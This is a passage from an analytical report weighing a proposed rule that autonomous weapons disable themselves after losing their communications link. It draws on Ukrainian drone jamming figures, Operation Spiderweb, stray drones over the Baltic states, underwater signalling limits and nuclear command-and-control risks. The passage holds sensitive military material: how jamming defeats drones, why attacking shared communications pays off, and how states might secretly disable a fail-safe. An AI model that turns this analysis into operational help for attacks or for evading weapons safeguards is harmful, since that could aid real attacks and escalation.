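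The same could happen to a drone that disarms its warhead and then crashes. The impact might damage the mechanism that keeps the warhead safe, or soldiers might set off the warhead while moving the wreck. If the wreck lay beside a mobile missile launcher, the explosion could be as alarming as the attack the fail-safe had prevented. The warhead therefore needs to stay safe after a crash as well as disarm quickly.

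A weapon that comes down may also reveal its technology to whoever recovers it, as an RQ-170 drone did in Iran in 2011. If the drone carried safeguards, they did not destroy what the Iranian government recovered.

A self-disabling device can also activate when nobody intends it to, as in the inadvertent terminations of the Global Hawk and a target missile. The owner notices this kind of failure at once because it has lost the aircraft or missile, but it may not notice that a fail-safe has stopped working until it is needed. Armed forces therefore have more incentive to prevent unintended activations than failures to activate, unless an outside body checks for both.

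### What carries over to autonomous weapons

The M85's failure rate is a poor guide to how well an electronic timer would work in a drone. The bomblet uses a small pyrotechnic device that has to survive being fired from a gun, and testing it uses it up. A drone's timer could run a check before every flight, and its owner could test it in training by cutting the signal hundreds of times. A drone also has more room for separate parts. An armed force that made the effort could probably achieve much better than 74 per cent.

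The problem of shared causes does apply to drones. In Norway, the M85's backup worked in 74 per cent of the bomblets where it had a chance to act, but in only 20 per cent of all those where the main fuze had failed. The gap could be just as large for a drone's fail-safe if it shared a computer or power supply with the targeting system. The model's term r is the chance that the fail-safe works once the link is down, in drones that already have a dangerous fault.

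In the earlier example, the link is down in 30 per cent of dangerous faults and operators stop half of the others. With r at 0.95, the rule reduced faulty strikes by 44 per cent. The reduction would be 34 per cent if r were 0.74, and only 9 per cent if r were 0.2. A test that cuts the link to a healthy drone would not distinguish between these values of r.

The number of dangerous weapons left behind also depends on how many are used. Norwegian People's Aid compares 500 ordinary missiles with 500 that each carry 950 bomblets. With a failure rate of 10 per cent, the ordinary missiles leave 50 unexploded warheads, while the missiles carrying bomblets leave 47,500 unexploded bomblets. Autonomous drones are more like the ordinary missiles, so the same failure rate would leave far fewer dangerous weapons than it did in Lebanon.

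But a drone whose fail-safe doesn't work can keep flying towards a target, unlike an unexploded bomblet, which stays where it fell. If jamming cut the links of 500 drones at once and each fail-safe worked 90 per cent of the time, about 50 drones would stay active without supervision. If each worked 99.9 per cent of the time, as US test ranges require of termination systems, there would still be a 39 per cent chance that at least one stayed active. Most of the active drones would have no other fault and might attack only what their owners intended. The danger comes from the few that have another fault or carry out an order their owners would have cancelled.

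We can't calculate a failure rate from the Black Sea mines, the RQ-170 or the Patriot shootdowns because there is no public count of the cases that ended well. King and colleagues could estimate a rate in Lebanon because they found a way to count the bomblets that had worked. To estimate one for drones, armed forces would have to record every lost link and what each aircraft did next.

These cases are better evidence of how people behave. The British Admiralty and Germany disagreed about compliance, and neither could inspect the other's mines. Governments repeated laboratory figures for the M85 after deminers had reported much worse ones. Human Rights Watch, which King and colleagues cite, found that the promise of a low failure rate had "lulled" British forces in Iraq into taking less care with the M85. Commanders who trusted a lost-link fail-safe might likewise send drones closer to nuclear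 forces. In the earlier example, an increase of about 10 per cent in dangerous faults would cancel the rule's benefit if r is 0.2, compared with 78 per cent if r is 0.95.

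## What happens when links are jammed or cannot exist?

Even a fail-safe that never malfunctioned would shut down working weapons whenever an enemy jammed their links for long enough. Russia and Ukraine jam each other's drones every day, so their war gives some idea of how often that would happen. An underwater vehicle may have no usable link for most of its mission even if nobody is jamming it.

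### How often jamming defeats drones in Ukraine

The most useful recent figures come from *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025), by a former Slovak officer who spent six months in 2024 and 2025 with a Ukrainian drone team in the Donbas. The team flew first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that an operator steers into a target using video from the drone's camera. Of the team's sorties, 43 per cent hit their target, and enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31 per cent. About 3 per cent failed because Ukrainian forces switched on their own jammers without warning, and at least another 3 per cent failed because of interference from other drones.

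This count comes from one team on one of the most active parts of the front, and Jajcay doesn't say how many sorties it covers. If there were 100, the true rate could be between about 22 and 40 per cent, given sampling error. The count may also be biased in both directions. Commanders sometimes insisted on flying when enemy jammers were almost certainly on, which raised the figure. But the team turned down other missions because of weather, technical problems or interference. If those missions count as failures, the success rate falls to between 20 and 30 per cent, which implies that about 30 to 53 per cent of requested missions never took off.

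Military units make much larger claims for their own jammers. A Ukrainian formation said it suppressed up to 95 per cent of enemy drones (7th Air Assault Corps' *95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems* (2025)), but gave no method. Another unit reported downing 696 Russian drones in 19 days by electronic warfare, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian unit downs 696 Russian drones in 19 days*. Nobody knows how many drones got through, so a success rate can't be calculated from that count.

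There seems to be no count like Jajcay's for 2026, and conditions have changed since he left. Molloy interviewed 38 Ukrainian and Australian practitioners and experts for *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*. She found that FPV drones had spread from two main frequency bands in 2023 to a range of about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and that the armies didn't have enough jammers to cover all of it. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* concludes that interference with control links has not broken Ukraine's small-drone force. Jamming may therefore defeat a smaller share of drones now, though the share probably still varies widely from place to place.

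If autonomous drones lost their links about as often as Jajcay's did, and their faults were unrelated to jamming, q in the earlier model would be roughly 0.3. The rule would prevent a useful number of faulty strikes, but it would also shut down about 31 of every 100 drones that had no fault.

### Keeping the link with a cable

Some drones avoid jamming by replacing the radio link with a fibre-optic cable, thinner than fishing line, that unrolls behind them. Russia first used these drones on a large scale in August 2024, against Ukrainian forces in its Kursk region, according to the Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*. Ukraine has since built its own, but its commander-in-chief said in January 2026 that it was still "catching up" (Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026)).

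A cable is close to ideal for a lost-link rule. An enemy can't jam it, and a break is as easy to detect as one in a mine's mooring cable. The operator also keeps a clear picture, which should make mistakes easier to notice.

The main limit of fibre-optic drones is range. In January 2026 most flew 15 to 25 km, and Molloy cites later reports of 40 to 50 km, with Russia trying to reach 65 km. Drones with these ranges can attack supply roads behind the front, but most nuclear forces are much farther away. The cable can also snag on trees, and it may tangle if the drone circles or doubles back, as an autonomous weapon would need to do when searching an area for targets.

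Fibre-optic cable has become expensive too. Its price rose from about $4 to nearly $30 per kilometre, and one Ukrainian manufacturer put the cable for a drone with a 30 km range at almost $1,000, according to UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine*, which summarises a Financial Times report. A whole radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350 (Kyiv Independent). Some manufacturers have gone back to radio control or fitted satellite terminals costing about $300. The terminals extend the range but make the link depend on satellites, which an adversary can attack.

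Long-range drones can also pass signals to one another. Yaroslav Filimonov, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes electronic-warfare equipment, describes Russian Shahed attack drones that relay data along a chain to and from their operators (Novyny.LIVE's *Hunting drones*). Under a shutdown rule, if an enemy shot down one drone in the chain, every drone beyond it might lose its link and shut down.

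### Doing without the link

The other response is onboard guidance, which lets a drone continue without its operator. It can do two different jobs, one of which is navigation. A drone described in IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* finds its position by comparing the view from a downward-facing camera with stored satellite images. It can then fly home or continue through the jammed area. This would improve a lost-link fail-safe, because a drone that has disarmed its warhead could leave an adversary's territory without satellite navigation.

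The second job is homing. The operator chooses a target on the screen, and the drone's software locks on to it so that the drone follows it even if the link fails. As of June 2025, such drones could not distinguish targets by themselves and still relied on people to choose them, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

Onboard guidance appears to make strikes much more likely to succeed. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, estimates that it raises the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Some of that improvement comes from reducing the skill pilots need, not from resisting jamming. The estimate doesn't come from a controlled comparison, and Jajcay's team did much better than 10–20 per cent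 without onboard guidance.

Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, out of nearly two million that it built. The study estimated that the armed forces wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones they bought in 2025 (Breaking Defense (2025)). The newsletter Trench Art later argued that the spread of AI guidance had largely solved the problem that disillusioned Jajcay. Filimonov, however, says that in 2025 developers were still testing drones that find and strike targets without an operator, and none was mass-produced.

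### What a shutdown rule would cost an armed force

The rule would change very little for an ordinary radio-controlled drone, which usually crashes when it loses its link. It would mainly reduce hits by drones that could have carried on without the link. If onboard guidance gives a 75 per cent chance of a hit, whether or not the link is working, 100 drones would score 75 hits without the rule. With the rule, the number of hits would depend on how many drones lose their link for longer than the timeout.

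| Share of drones shut down | Hits per 100 drones | Drones needed for 75 hits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75 | 100 |
| 31% | 52 | 145 |
| 60% | 30 | 250 |
| 95% | 4 | 2,000 |

An armed force could make up for the level of jamming Jajcay reported by building about 50% more drones. At the level the Ukrainian corps claimed, it would need 20 times as many, and the guidance would be almost worthless. A force that used jammers would also shut down its own weapons, sometimes for several hours.

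Whether the rule covers these drones depends on how "autonomous" is defined. If an operator has already chosen the target, the drone is probably semi-autonomous and the rule wouldn't apply. Most drones with onboard guidance in Ukraine seem to be of this kind. The rule would forbid the next step in their development, a drone that crosses a jammed area and then looks for a target on its own.

Even if the rule did cover homing drones, a moderate timeout might still let many of them finish their attacks. CSIS reports that the software recognises targets at about 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in good conditions. With a 60-second timeout, a drone flying at 60 km/h that lost its link 1 km from the target would arrive just as the timer ran out. With a 10-second timeout, it would disarm itself before arriving unless it lost its link within about 170 metres of the target. The longer timeout would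 therefore allow most of these attacks, including those by drones that had locked on to the wrong vehicle.

### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked at least five Russian airfields that held strategic bombers and surveillance aircraft, in what the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) called Operation Spiderweb. The targets were in the Murmansk, Irkutsk, Ryazan and Amur regions, according to Kyiv Post, so some were thousands of kilometres from Ukraine. Ukrainian agents had brought small drones close to the bases in lorries and launched them from there.

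The SBU said the drones struck 41 aircraft and claimed many were beyond repair, but the number destroyed or damaged is disputed. Euromaidan Press' *Spiderweb operation* lists the types the SBU named, including Tu-95 and Tu-160 strategic bombers, Tu-22 medium-range bombers and A-50 early-warning aircraft. Several of these types can carry nuclear weapons, which makes this the clearest case of small drones attacking part of a nuclear power's deterrent.

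Some of the drones reportedly kept going after they lost contact. The SBU, quoted by Janes, said they "switched to performing a mission using artificial intelligence along a preplanned route." The warhead then activated automatically when the drone reached a target someone had designated. Firstpost's *Ukraine releases new footage of daring AI drone strikes* repeats the statement, citing Politico, and adds that the system combined AI with manual intervention by operators.

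These reports all repeat one claim by the SBU, which carried out the attack, so they don't confirm it independently. The SBU had a reason to advertise its technology, and it didn't say how many drones had switched or whether any of them hit an aircraft. An SBU source told Ukrinform's *Source* that operators had controlled the drones in real time from thousands of kilometres away. Both accounts could be true if onboard guidance was only a backup. Janes also reports that the software could fly a drone to preset waypoints, and thinks operators probably took over near the target. The SBU's claim is plausible but weak evidence for what any particular drone did.

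If the account is right, a shutdown rule that covered these drones would have disabled the ones that lost their signal. Drones with a working link could still have attacked. Ukraine meant to hit the bombers, so the operation can't show how many mistaken strikes the rule would prevent. But it does show that states would have to give up a backup that may have helped a much weaker country hit some of its enemy's most valuable aircraft.

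The SBU's drones might also fall outside the rule. They were arguably semi-autonomous, even after losing contact, if people chose the individual aircraft in advance, but closer to autonomous weapons if people chose only a type of aircraft and left the drones to select which one to attack. The phrase "specifically designated target" suggests that people chose the individual aircraft, but an inspector would find it hard to tell from the wreckage.

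### Drones that strayed into NATO countries

In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones flew into Poland. WTOP News' *Europe faces stray Ukrainian drones as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports* (2026) treats the incident as a sign of gaps in NATO's air defences and doesn't establish why the drones were there. Without evidence that the drones had lost their links, or even that they entered Poland by accident, we can learn little from the incident about a rule that disables autonomous weapons when communications are lost.

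More is known about the Ukrainian drones that strayed over the Baltic states and Finland in 2026, while Ukraine was attacking Russian oil ports nearby. In March, three came down in three countries within about 48 hours (Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026)). One crashed in Lithuania after flying over Belarus. Another exploded in south-eastern Latvia, about ten minutes after radar had detected it. The third hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, less than 50 km from the Russian port of Ust-Luga. Nobody was hurt. A few days later, a drone crashed in Finland with an unexploded warhead (Ta Nea's *Συναγερμός σε Εσθονία και Λετονία* (2026)).

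The incidents continued for the rest of the year. Latvia's defence minister and prime minister resigned after drones entered the country on 7 May, and on 19 May a Romanian fighter shot down a drone over Estonia. On 1 September a drone heading for the Estonian city of Narva turned back before reaching the border, and half an hour later another entered south-eastern Estonia (Myronyshena (2026), in *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*). At least four drones entered Baltic airspace on the night before 11 November, when officials told people in all three Baltic countries to take shelter (Sytas and Golubkova (2026), in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*). On 27 November a drone of unknown origin briefly entered Latvia (Cole (2026), in *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*).

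Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, said that 39 Ukrainian drones had entered the country's airspace on 12 days by early December, and that six had fallen on its territory (Daily Baltic, *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times*, 2026). He added that thousands of drones had attacked targets in Russia near Estonia over the same period, so at most about 2 per cent strayed across the border.

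Russian interference is a likely cause, but nobody has proved it for most of these flights. Herem also listed route-planning mistakes, technical errors and damage from Russian air defences, and had no confirmed explanation for one of the November incursions. On flights of up to 1,000 km, a small navigation error can grow into a large one. Lithuania's foreign minister said Russia was deliberately redirecting the drones, while Military Times found it unclear whether the incursions were simply a by-product of Russia's defences. Moscow has accused Ukraine of using NATO airspace as cover (Hindustan Times' *Latvia says NATO jets activated after brief airspace threat*). Ukraine denies planning routes through Estonia, and Herem said the recovered parts gave no evidence that it had.

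Even if interference caused every incident, the drones may not have lost a communications link. Officials mostly blame jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation, which interferes with how a drone finds its position. A drone with a false position can still receive valid signals from its controllers, so its lost-link timer would keep resetting. Other drones may have been following a preset route with no link at all. A rule that disabled every drone without a link would have shut those down soon after launch, hundreds of kilometres from Estonia, but it would also have made that kind of attack impossible. And a drone that flies to preset coordinates doesn't select its own target, so it may not count as an autonomous weapon.

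Inactivation would have helped most if a drone had a link, lost it near the Russian ports and then wandered. At 50 m/s, a drone would fly the 50 km from Ust-Luga to Auvere in about 17 minutes, so a three-minute timeout would have expired well before it arrived. It could then have disarmed itself and come down in Russia. Disarming alone would not have stopped it from hitting the chimney, and might have left an unexploded warhead, as in Finland.

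A drone that strayed the same distance in another region might have come down beside a missile base. These incidents are therefore a reasonable guide to how a stray weapon might reach nuclear forces, but guarding against most of them would require a safeguard that checks the weapon's position as well as its communications.

### Why a weapon can't tell what cut its link

A weapon's receiver can detect that no valid signal has arrived, but this has many possible causes, which the weapon may be unable to distinguish. Jajcay describes drones losing contact behind buildings and hills, or when they got close to the ground. About a quarter of his team's drones had faults that stopped them taking off, most often in the radio receiver or the video transmitter. Operators may also stop transmitting on purpose, because an enemy can trace their signals.

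Jamming is sometimes easier to recognise, because it raises the level of radio noise. But a friendly drone on the same channel or a friendly soldier's portable jammer can raise it too, and a faulty receiver can register noise that isn't there. A weapon could use the noise level, its position and a map of the terrain to make a reasonable guess about the cause, but it couldn't rely on that guess, particularly if an enemy was also feeding it a false position.

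The simplest version of the rule disables a weapon whenever it loses its link, so the weapon does not need to identify the cause. The cause matters only if governments want exceptions. If they allowed a weapon to continue when it was jammed but not when its radio was broken, armed forces could keep most of their weapons working in battle, but a weapon with a damaged receiver might wrongly classify the fault as jamming and keep attacking.

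Jamming also makes a lost link a weaker sign of other faults. Suppose 1 per cent of drones have a dangerous fault, and half of these faults also disable the radio. On a range without jamming, where only 1 per cent of the other drones lose contact, about a third of the drones that shut down would be faulty. If jamming cut the links of 31 per cent of the others, as it did for Jajcay's team, only about 2 per cent of those that shut down would be faulty. The fail-safe would stop slightly more faulty drones than before, but a shutdown would no longer be much evidence that a drone was faulty.

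A false signal, whether from an adversary or from a fault in the owner's network, can keep an unsupervised weapon active or shut down one that is working properly. Encryption and message counters make this harder, but not every drone has them. Jajcay's drones used unencrypted analogue radio, which anyone could listen to by tuning to the right frequency.

Shutting down a well-protected weapon is easier than keeping it active, because it takes only enough noise to block the real messages, while keeping the weapon active requires a forged one. GIS Reports also finds that Russian electronic warfare is much better at noise than at systematic deception. This difference helps prevent accidental strikes, since interference will usually make the weapon safe, but the weapon's owner will also see it as a way for the enemy to switch the weapon off.

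### Links under water

Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs radio waves very quickly. A wave's amplitude falls by a factor of about 2.7 over a distance known as the skin depth,

δ = 1/√(πfμσ),

where f is the frequency, μ is the magnetic permeability of water and σ is its conductivity, about 4 siemens per metre in the ocean. After about seven skin depths, only a millionth of the power remains.

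| Frequency | Depth at which a millionth of the power remains |
|---|---|
| 915 megahertz, a common band for drones over Ukraine in 2023 | About 10 cm |
| 1 megahertz | 1.7 m |
| 20 kilohertz | 12 m |
| 76 hertz | 200 m |

Navies use very low frequencies, around 20 kilohertz, to send short messages to submarines near the surface. Lower frequencies reach deeper, but they need enormous antennas and may take minutes to send a few characters. Both links are one-way, because an underwater vehicle can't carry a transmitter large enough to reply. A shore station could keep resetting a vehicle's timer this way, but nobody would be supervising the vehicle.

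Sound travels much farther through water than radio does, but at only about 1,500 metres per second. If a supervising ship is 10 km from the vehicle, a question and its answer take at least 13 seconds. Acoustic modems typically manage a few thousand bits per second over a few kilometres, and less over longer distances or in noisy water. At 1,000 bits per second, a 100-kilobyte image would take more than 13 minutes to arrive, so the operator couldn't watch an attack develop as a drone pilot does.

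Acoustic signals also give the vehicle away. If it sent a sound signal every minute to prove it was supervised, a missile submarine's crew listening for other vessels would learn that something was following them. The supervising ship would also have to stay nearby. A cable avoids the noise, and submarines have long guided torpedoes by wire, but a vehicle can't trail a cable while following a submarine for weeks.

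The main alternative is for the vehicle to surface and use a satellite. A vehicle that surfaced for five minutes every six hours, with a three-minute timeout, would be active for about eight minutes in each cycle, or 2 per cent of the time. It would spend most of those minutes at the surface, where it is badly placed to follow a submarine. To stay active throughout the cycle, it would need a timeout of almost six hours, in which it could travel more than 100 km at 5 m/s.

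Applied literally, Klare and Liang's rule would therefore effectively ban arming vehicles that trail missile submarines. This may be one of its more valuable benefits. In its submission to the UN, the Arms Control Association warns that a state might put its nuclear weapons on higher alert in a crisis if it feared that a swarm could find its submerged submarines. Unarmed vehicles would give the state a little more time, because its adversary would need to send something else to sink the submarine.

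But the rule wouldn't stop an adversary from tracking submarines with unarmed vehicles, and locating a submarine is the hardest part of destroying it. The danger isn't immediate. In a brief for the Arms Control Association, Klare and Liang describe swarms that watch key sea passages as speculation by some analysts, and note that navies have yet to master sensors such as laser ranging and magnetic detection. They expect mobile launchers on land to become vulnerable sooner. Governments that want to protect missile submarines could ban armed trailing vehicles directly, which would be clearer than a communications rule that has the same effect only because seawater impedes communication.

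Russia's Poseidon is a harder case because this underwater vehicle carries a nuclear warhead. An attack with it would be nuclear use, whereas the other weapons discussed here might only provoke nuclear use. If the crew launching it sets its destination beforehand, Poseidon arguably works more like a slow missile than an autonomous weapon, and the rule might not cover it.

A fail-safe would still have some appeal, because governments might agree to a ceasefire while a vehicle was on its way and have no way to signal it deep under water. At an illustrative speed of 25 m/s, crossing 5,000 km of ocean would take more than two days. Designers could require the vehicle to come near the surface at set times to receive fresh permission, and to disarm itself if none arrived. If it then sank, it would leave a nuclear warhead on the seabed.

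If Russia intended Poseidon for retaliation, it would object that an enemy's first strike might destroy the transmitters that send the permission. The vehicle would then disarm itself in the situation Russia had built it for. The Soviet Union designed Perimeter as a fail-deadly system for the same reason.

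## Could the rule itself make nuclear war more likely?

Under a shutdown rule, an enemy could disable working weapons by cutting their communications. If nuclear forces used the same communications, an attack meant only to stop drones could look like the start of a nuclear war. The rule might then cause the kind of crisis that Klare and Liang want to prevent.

### Why an enemy would attack the links

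Suppose a satellite carries commands to 200 drones, and each drone has a 75 per cent chance of hitting its target whether or not its link works. Without the rule, an enemy gains nothing by destroying the satellite, because the drones carry on and score about 150 hits. To stop them, the enemy would have to shoot them down one by one. With the rule, destroying the satellite prevents all of those hits, because the drones are disabled when they lose the link.

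The enemy would probably try jamming first. Jammers near the front are cheap, and they usually don't affect anything that nuclear forces rely on. If jamming didn't work, the enemy might turn to missiles or cyber-attacks. An armed force that responded to the rule by buying communication links that are harder to jam could therefore push its enemy towards more destructive attacks.

A reversible shutdown wastes fewer working weapons than a permanent one, but it gives the enemy more reason to destroy communications equipment. The enemy can trigger a permanent shutdown by jamming the link for slightly longer than the timeout. If operators can rearm the weapons when contact returns, the enemy has to keep the link down for the rest of the battle, and the surest way to do that is to destroy the satellite or its ground station.

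### Which systems serve both kinds of force

Several types of equipment either serve both nuclear and conventional forces or are vulnerable to conventional attack. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) lists satellites for early warning, communication and surveillance; ground-based radars and transmitters; and communication aircraft.

Only some nuclear warning and communication systems could carry a drone's link. An early-warning radar doesn't send commands to drones, so the rule gives an enemy little extra reason to attack it. The objection that the rule encourages such attacks applies mainly to communication satellites, transmitters and relay aircraft. US strategic communication satellites carry messages from national leaders to nuclear forces and also between conventional forces. The best-known example is the Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF) satellites, which handle encrypted military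 communications.

Outsiders know little about how these systems share their work. According to a study covered in Breaking Defense's *NC3 space systems face critical modernization challenges, new study finds* (2024), nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is one of the least understood parts of the US nuclear arsenal, partly because of secrecy. An enemy planning to cut communications with some drones might not know what else it would disrupt.

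Most drones today don't need a nuclear communications satellite. Live video takes far more capacity than a launch order, so it usually travels over commercial or other high-capacity satellites. But the signal that resets a lost-link timer needs very little. An armed force could send the video over an ordinary satellite and the timer signal over its most jam-resistant one, which it may well have built for use in a nuclear war. In that case the rule would increase entanglement, and an enemy trying to stop the drones would have a new reason to attack a nuclear system.

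### Bracken on attacking communications

In *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3* (2020), the political scientist Paul Bracken argues that armed forces plan to attack enemy communications without considering how the enemy might escalate. He says deterrence needs capability, credibility and communications, but governments spend heavily on the first two and neglect the third. He also doubts that civilian leaders understand what these plans involve. They might approve an attack as "conventional" when its consequences would not be conventional.

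An attack on communications is alarming partly because planners have long expected a nuclear war to begin with one. Bracken writes that many Cold War games and Strategic Air Command studies opened with a Soviet nuclear strike on Washington and high-altitude nuclear explosions over Nebraska, which would knock out the power and telephone networks. The attacks were meant to make the American response disorganized and weak. Officers who have trained on that scenario might suspect that a nuclear war was starting if their satellites stopped working during a crisis, as in the misinterpreted warnings that Acton describes.

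Broken communications also make a misunderstanding harder to correct. Bracken's main example is 11 September 2001, when a small non-nuclear attack unintentionally disrupted US command. At 10:03, military air-defence staff first asked for someone from the civil aviation agency to join an emergency call. A representative joined 14 minutes later but knew nothing about emergency procedures.

Meanwhile the president's aircraft was heading for a base where crews had been loading live nuclear warheads onto bombers for an unrelated exercise. Vladimir Putin wanted to know why the United States was raising its alert level, and the White House couldn't put him through to the president. Nothing worse followed, and the two countries were not in a crisis with each other. The episode is good evidence that command systems fail in ways nobody planned for, but we can learn little from it about how often such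 failures lead to escalation.

Bracken wants planners to distinguish attacks intended to disrupt communications from attacks that disrupt them as a side effect, and to assess the damage in advance, as they already do for civilian casualties. He doesn't propose a ban on attacking communications. A lost-link rule would make his proposal harder to follow, because it would give commanders a strong military reason to target communications deliberately.

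His essay contains no measurements, so we can't use it to estimate how many extra attacks the rule would cause. It does support two steps in the objection, that communications are attractive targets and that planners may underestimate the danger of attacking them.

### Pressure to strike before the links fail

The rule could also give the owner of the weapons a reason to strike first. Suppose a state has 500 drones, again with a 75 per cent chance of a hit, and expects its enemy to cut 60 per cent of their links soon after fighting begins. It can expect 375 hits if it attacks while every link is working, but only 150 if it waits until the links are cut. Without the rule, losing the links would not reduce the expected number of hits, since the drones would work equally well after losing contact.

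The enemy can do the same calculation and may decide to attack the communication links before the drones take off. Each side then has a reason to act early, which is dangerous even if both are thinking only about a conventional war.

A state that waited too long to act might see most of its autonomous weapons shut down within an hour. Horowitz and colleagues argue that the fear of losing quickly could push leaders towards drastic measures, including nuclear first use if they thought their regime or nuclear command was at risk. The rule would add most to that fear in states that relied heavily on autonomous weapons and had poor communications.

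*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) provides some experimental evidence on how people behave when they fear that their nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) are vulnerable. The researchers ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of an imaginary state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong rival. They told some teams that their own NC3 was vulnerable to cyber-attack, some that they could attack the rival's NC3, some that both were true and some that neither was. The teams faced one mild crisis and one more severe one.

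Vulnerable teams did not rush to use nuclear weapons. Some responded by giving launch authority to lower-level commanders or relying on automated launch, which makes accidental use more likely. The researchers found that overconfidence was a greater danger, because teams that could attack the rival's NC3 were drawn to aggressive counterforce campaigns.

This weakens the claim that vulnerable links lead directly to a nuclear first strike. But a state that believed it could switch off its opponent's drones would somewhat resemble the overconfident teams, and might take risks it would otherwise avoid. The comparison is loose, because the game was about hacking nuclear command systems, not jamming conventional weapons, and because players knew that nobody would die.

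### Silence and nuclear forces in the Cold War

The United States had a kind of lost-link rule for its nuclear bombers. Under Strategic Air Command's "positive control" procedure, bombers sent towards their targets turned back unless they received an order to continue, so they would return if the alarm was false or a radio failed. This let commanders launch bombers that a Soviet attack might have destroyed on the ground, without committing the country to war.

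Under positive control, US bombers turned back unless they received an order to attack, so an enemy could stop them by blocking the order or killing everyone able to give it. This reduced the risk of an accidental attack, but it made retaliation depend on communications, which gave the Soviet Union a reason to attack those communications. The proposed rule would involve a similar trade-off for autonomous weapons, though much less would be at stake if a single weapon turned back.

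One remedy was to make a launch order harder to stop. In 1968 the United States began using an automated system to send launch messages to its forces. According to Horowitz and colleagues, a person had to start the transmission, but it could then continue even if an attack destroyed the command centres. This kind of automation protects a human decision without replacing it, and armed forces could use it to protect the signals that keep autonomous weapons active.

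The Soviet Perimeter system addressed the opposite fear, that a first strike would kill the leadership and prevent retaliation. If it lost contact with the General Staff after a nuclear explosion, it would transfer launch authority to duty officers in a bunker.

Former Soviet officers said that Perimeter's main purpose was to reassure their own leaders. If retaliation was certain, those leaders could wait when a warning was ambiguous, and would feel less pressure to use their missiles before losing them. Perimeter may therefore have made a hasty launch less likely while making another kind of accident more likely. If a nuclear explosion from some cause other than an enemy strike had coincided with a breakdown in communications, a few officers underground would have had to decide whether to start a nuclear war, with no superior to consult.

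Perimeter also changed what an American attack on Soviet communications would have achieved. Cutting communications prevents retaliation under a system like positive control, but once Perimeter had detected an explosion, cutting them would have removed Soviet leaders' chance to order a halt. American planners would have had a good reason to leave the communications alone if they had known this, but the Soviet Union didn't tell the United States about the system.

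Delegation was another remedy. US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated the authority to use nuclear weapons in various circumstances, according to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025). By the 1980s, according to Bracken, communications had become the weak link in the US nuclear posture, and more missiles were of little use if an enemy could paralyse the system that ordered their launch. The United States spent heavily on protecting communications and clarified who could order retaliation if the president was dead or out of reach. Delegation allows retaliation even if an enemy kills or isolates the leadership, but it gives more people the ability to start a nuclear war by mistake or without permission.

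The United States began delegating authority well before the 1980s, so worries about communications in that decade can't be the whole explanation. Still, the historical record and the wargame both suggest that leaders are more willing to let someone or something else make the decision when they doubt that their orders will get through.

This history doesn't show that a rule for conventional drones would have the same effect. A government could lose contact with every drone it owned and still reach its missile submarines. The rule would encourage delegation only if it led an enemy to attack communications that nuclear forces also used, and the attack, or fear of one, convinced leaders that they were losing control of those forces.

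### Who would evade the rule?

Horowitz and colleagues argue that the states most worried about their ability to retaliate are also the most willing to accept risky automation. If a state expects to lose most of its missiles in a first strike, it can't wait to respond, so it may accept a higher risk of accidents in exchange for speed. A state with secure nuclear forces can miss the first signs of an attack and still retaliate later.

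They give several examples. Chinese officials worry more about failing to detect a real attack than about a false alarm, while US officials worry mainly about false alarms. Russia presented Poseidon as a response to American missile defences. In 2012 a Russian air force general said Russia could have an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s, whereas the US general in charge of nuclear bombers said in 2016 that he liked having a "man in the loop". These examples fit the argument but don't test it. The United States also accepted the risks of delegation when it had one of the two largest nuclear arsenals.

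If the argument is right, insecure states will find a lost-link rule especially hard to accept. For example, a state might use drones to defend its mobile missile launchers against air attack. It would need them most when an enemy is attacking its communications, which is when the rule would shut them down. The state might reject the rule, set a timeout of several hours, or agree to the rule and secretly install a wartime setting that disables the fail-safe.

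Secretly evading the rule is probably more dangerous than openly rejecting it. An enemy that trusted the fail-safe might escalate the conflict by attacking the communications to shut down the drones, but gain nothing because the drones kept fighting.

Some states may even want their opponents to believe that machines are in control. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public. Respondents read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia and a Russian threat to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervened. Some also read that a computer would carry out the threat automatically.

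Members of the public were over 13 percentage points more likely to believe the automated threat. Members of parliament did not find it more believable on average, but they were nine points more likely to support backing down. The sample of politicians is small to detect a gap of that size, and the results were inconsistent. The survey was also about automating nuclear launch, which a rule for conventional weapons wouldn't prevent. Still, the results suggest that giving up human control can bring a diplomatic advantage as well as a military one.

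The rule could still serve its purpose even if insecure states evaded it. The most worrying accident is a faulty weapon from a strong state hitting the nuclear forces of a weaker one that already fears losing them. To prevent this, the strong state has to fit the fail-safe. If the United States complied and China did not, Chinese launchers would still be safer from faulty American drones. But the United States would probably be reluctant to accept a restriction that its opponent ignored.

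### Are communications already targets?

Supporters of the rule can reply that armed forces will attack each other's communications anyway. Bracken calls communications "a prime target". The Carnegie Endowment (2019) says that in a war between the United States and China or Russia, each side might attack the other's command and communications systems to gain an advantage in the fighting. Acton thinks China or Russia would have strong incentives to strike US early-warning systems. These are expert judgements about wars that haven't happened, but the constant jamming in Ukraine also supports the point.

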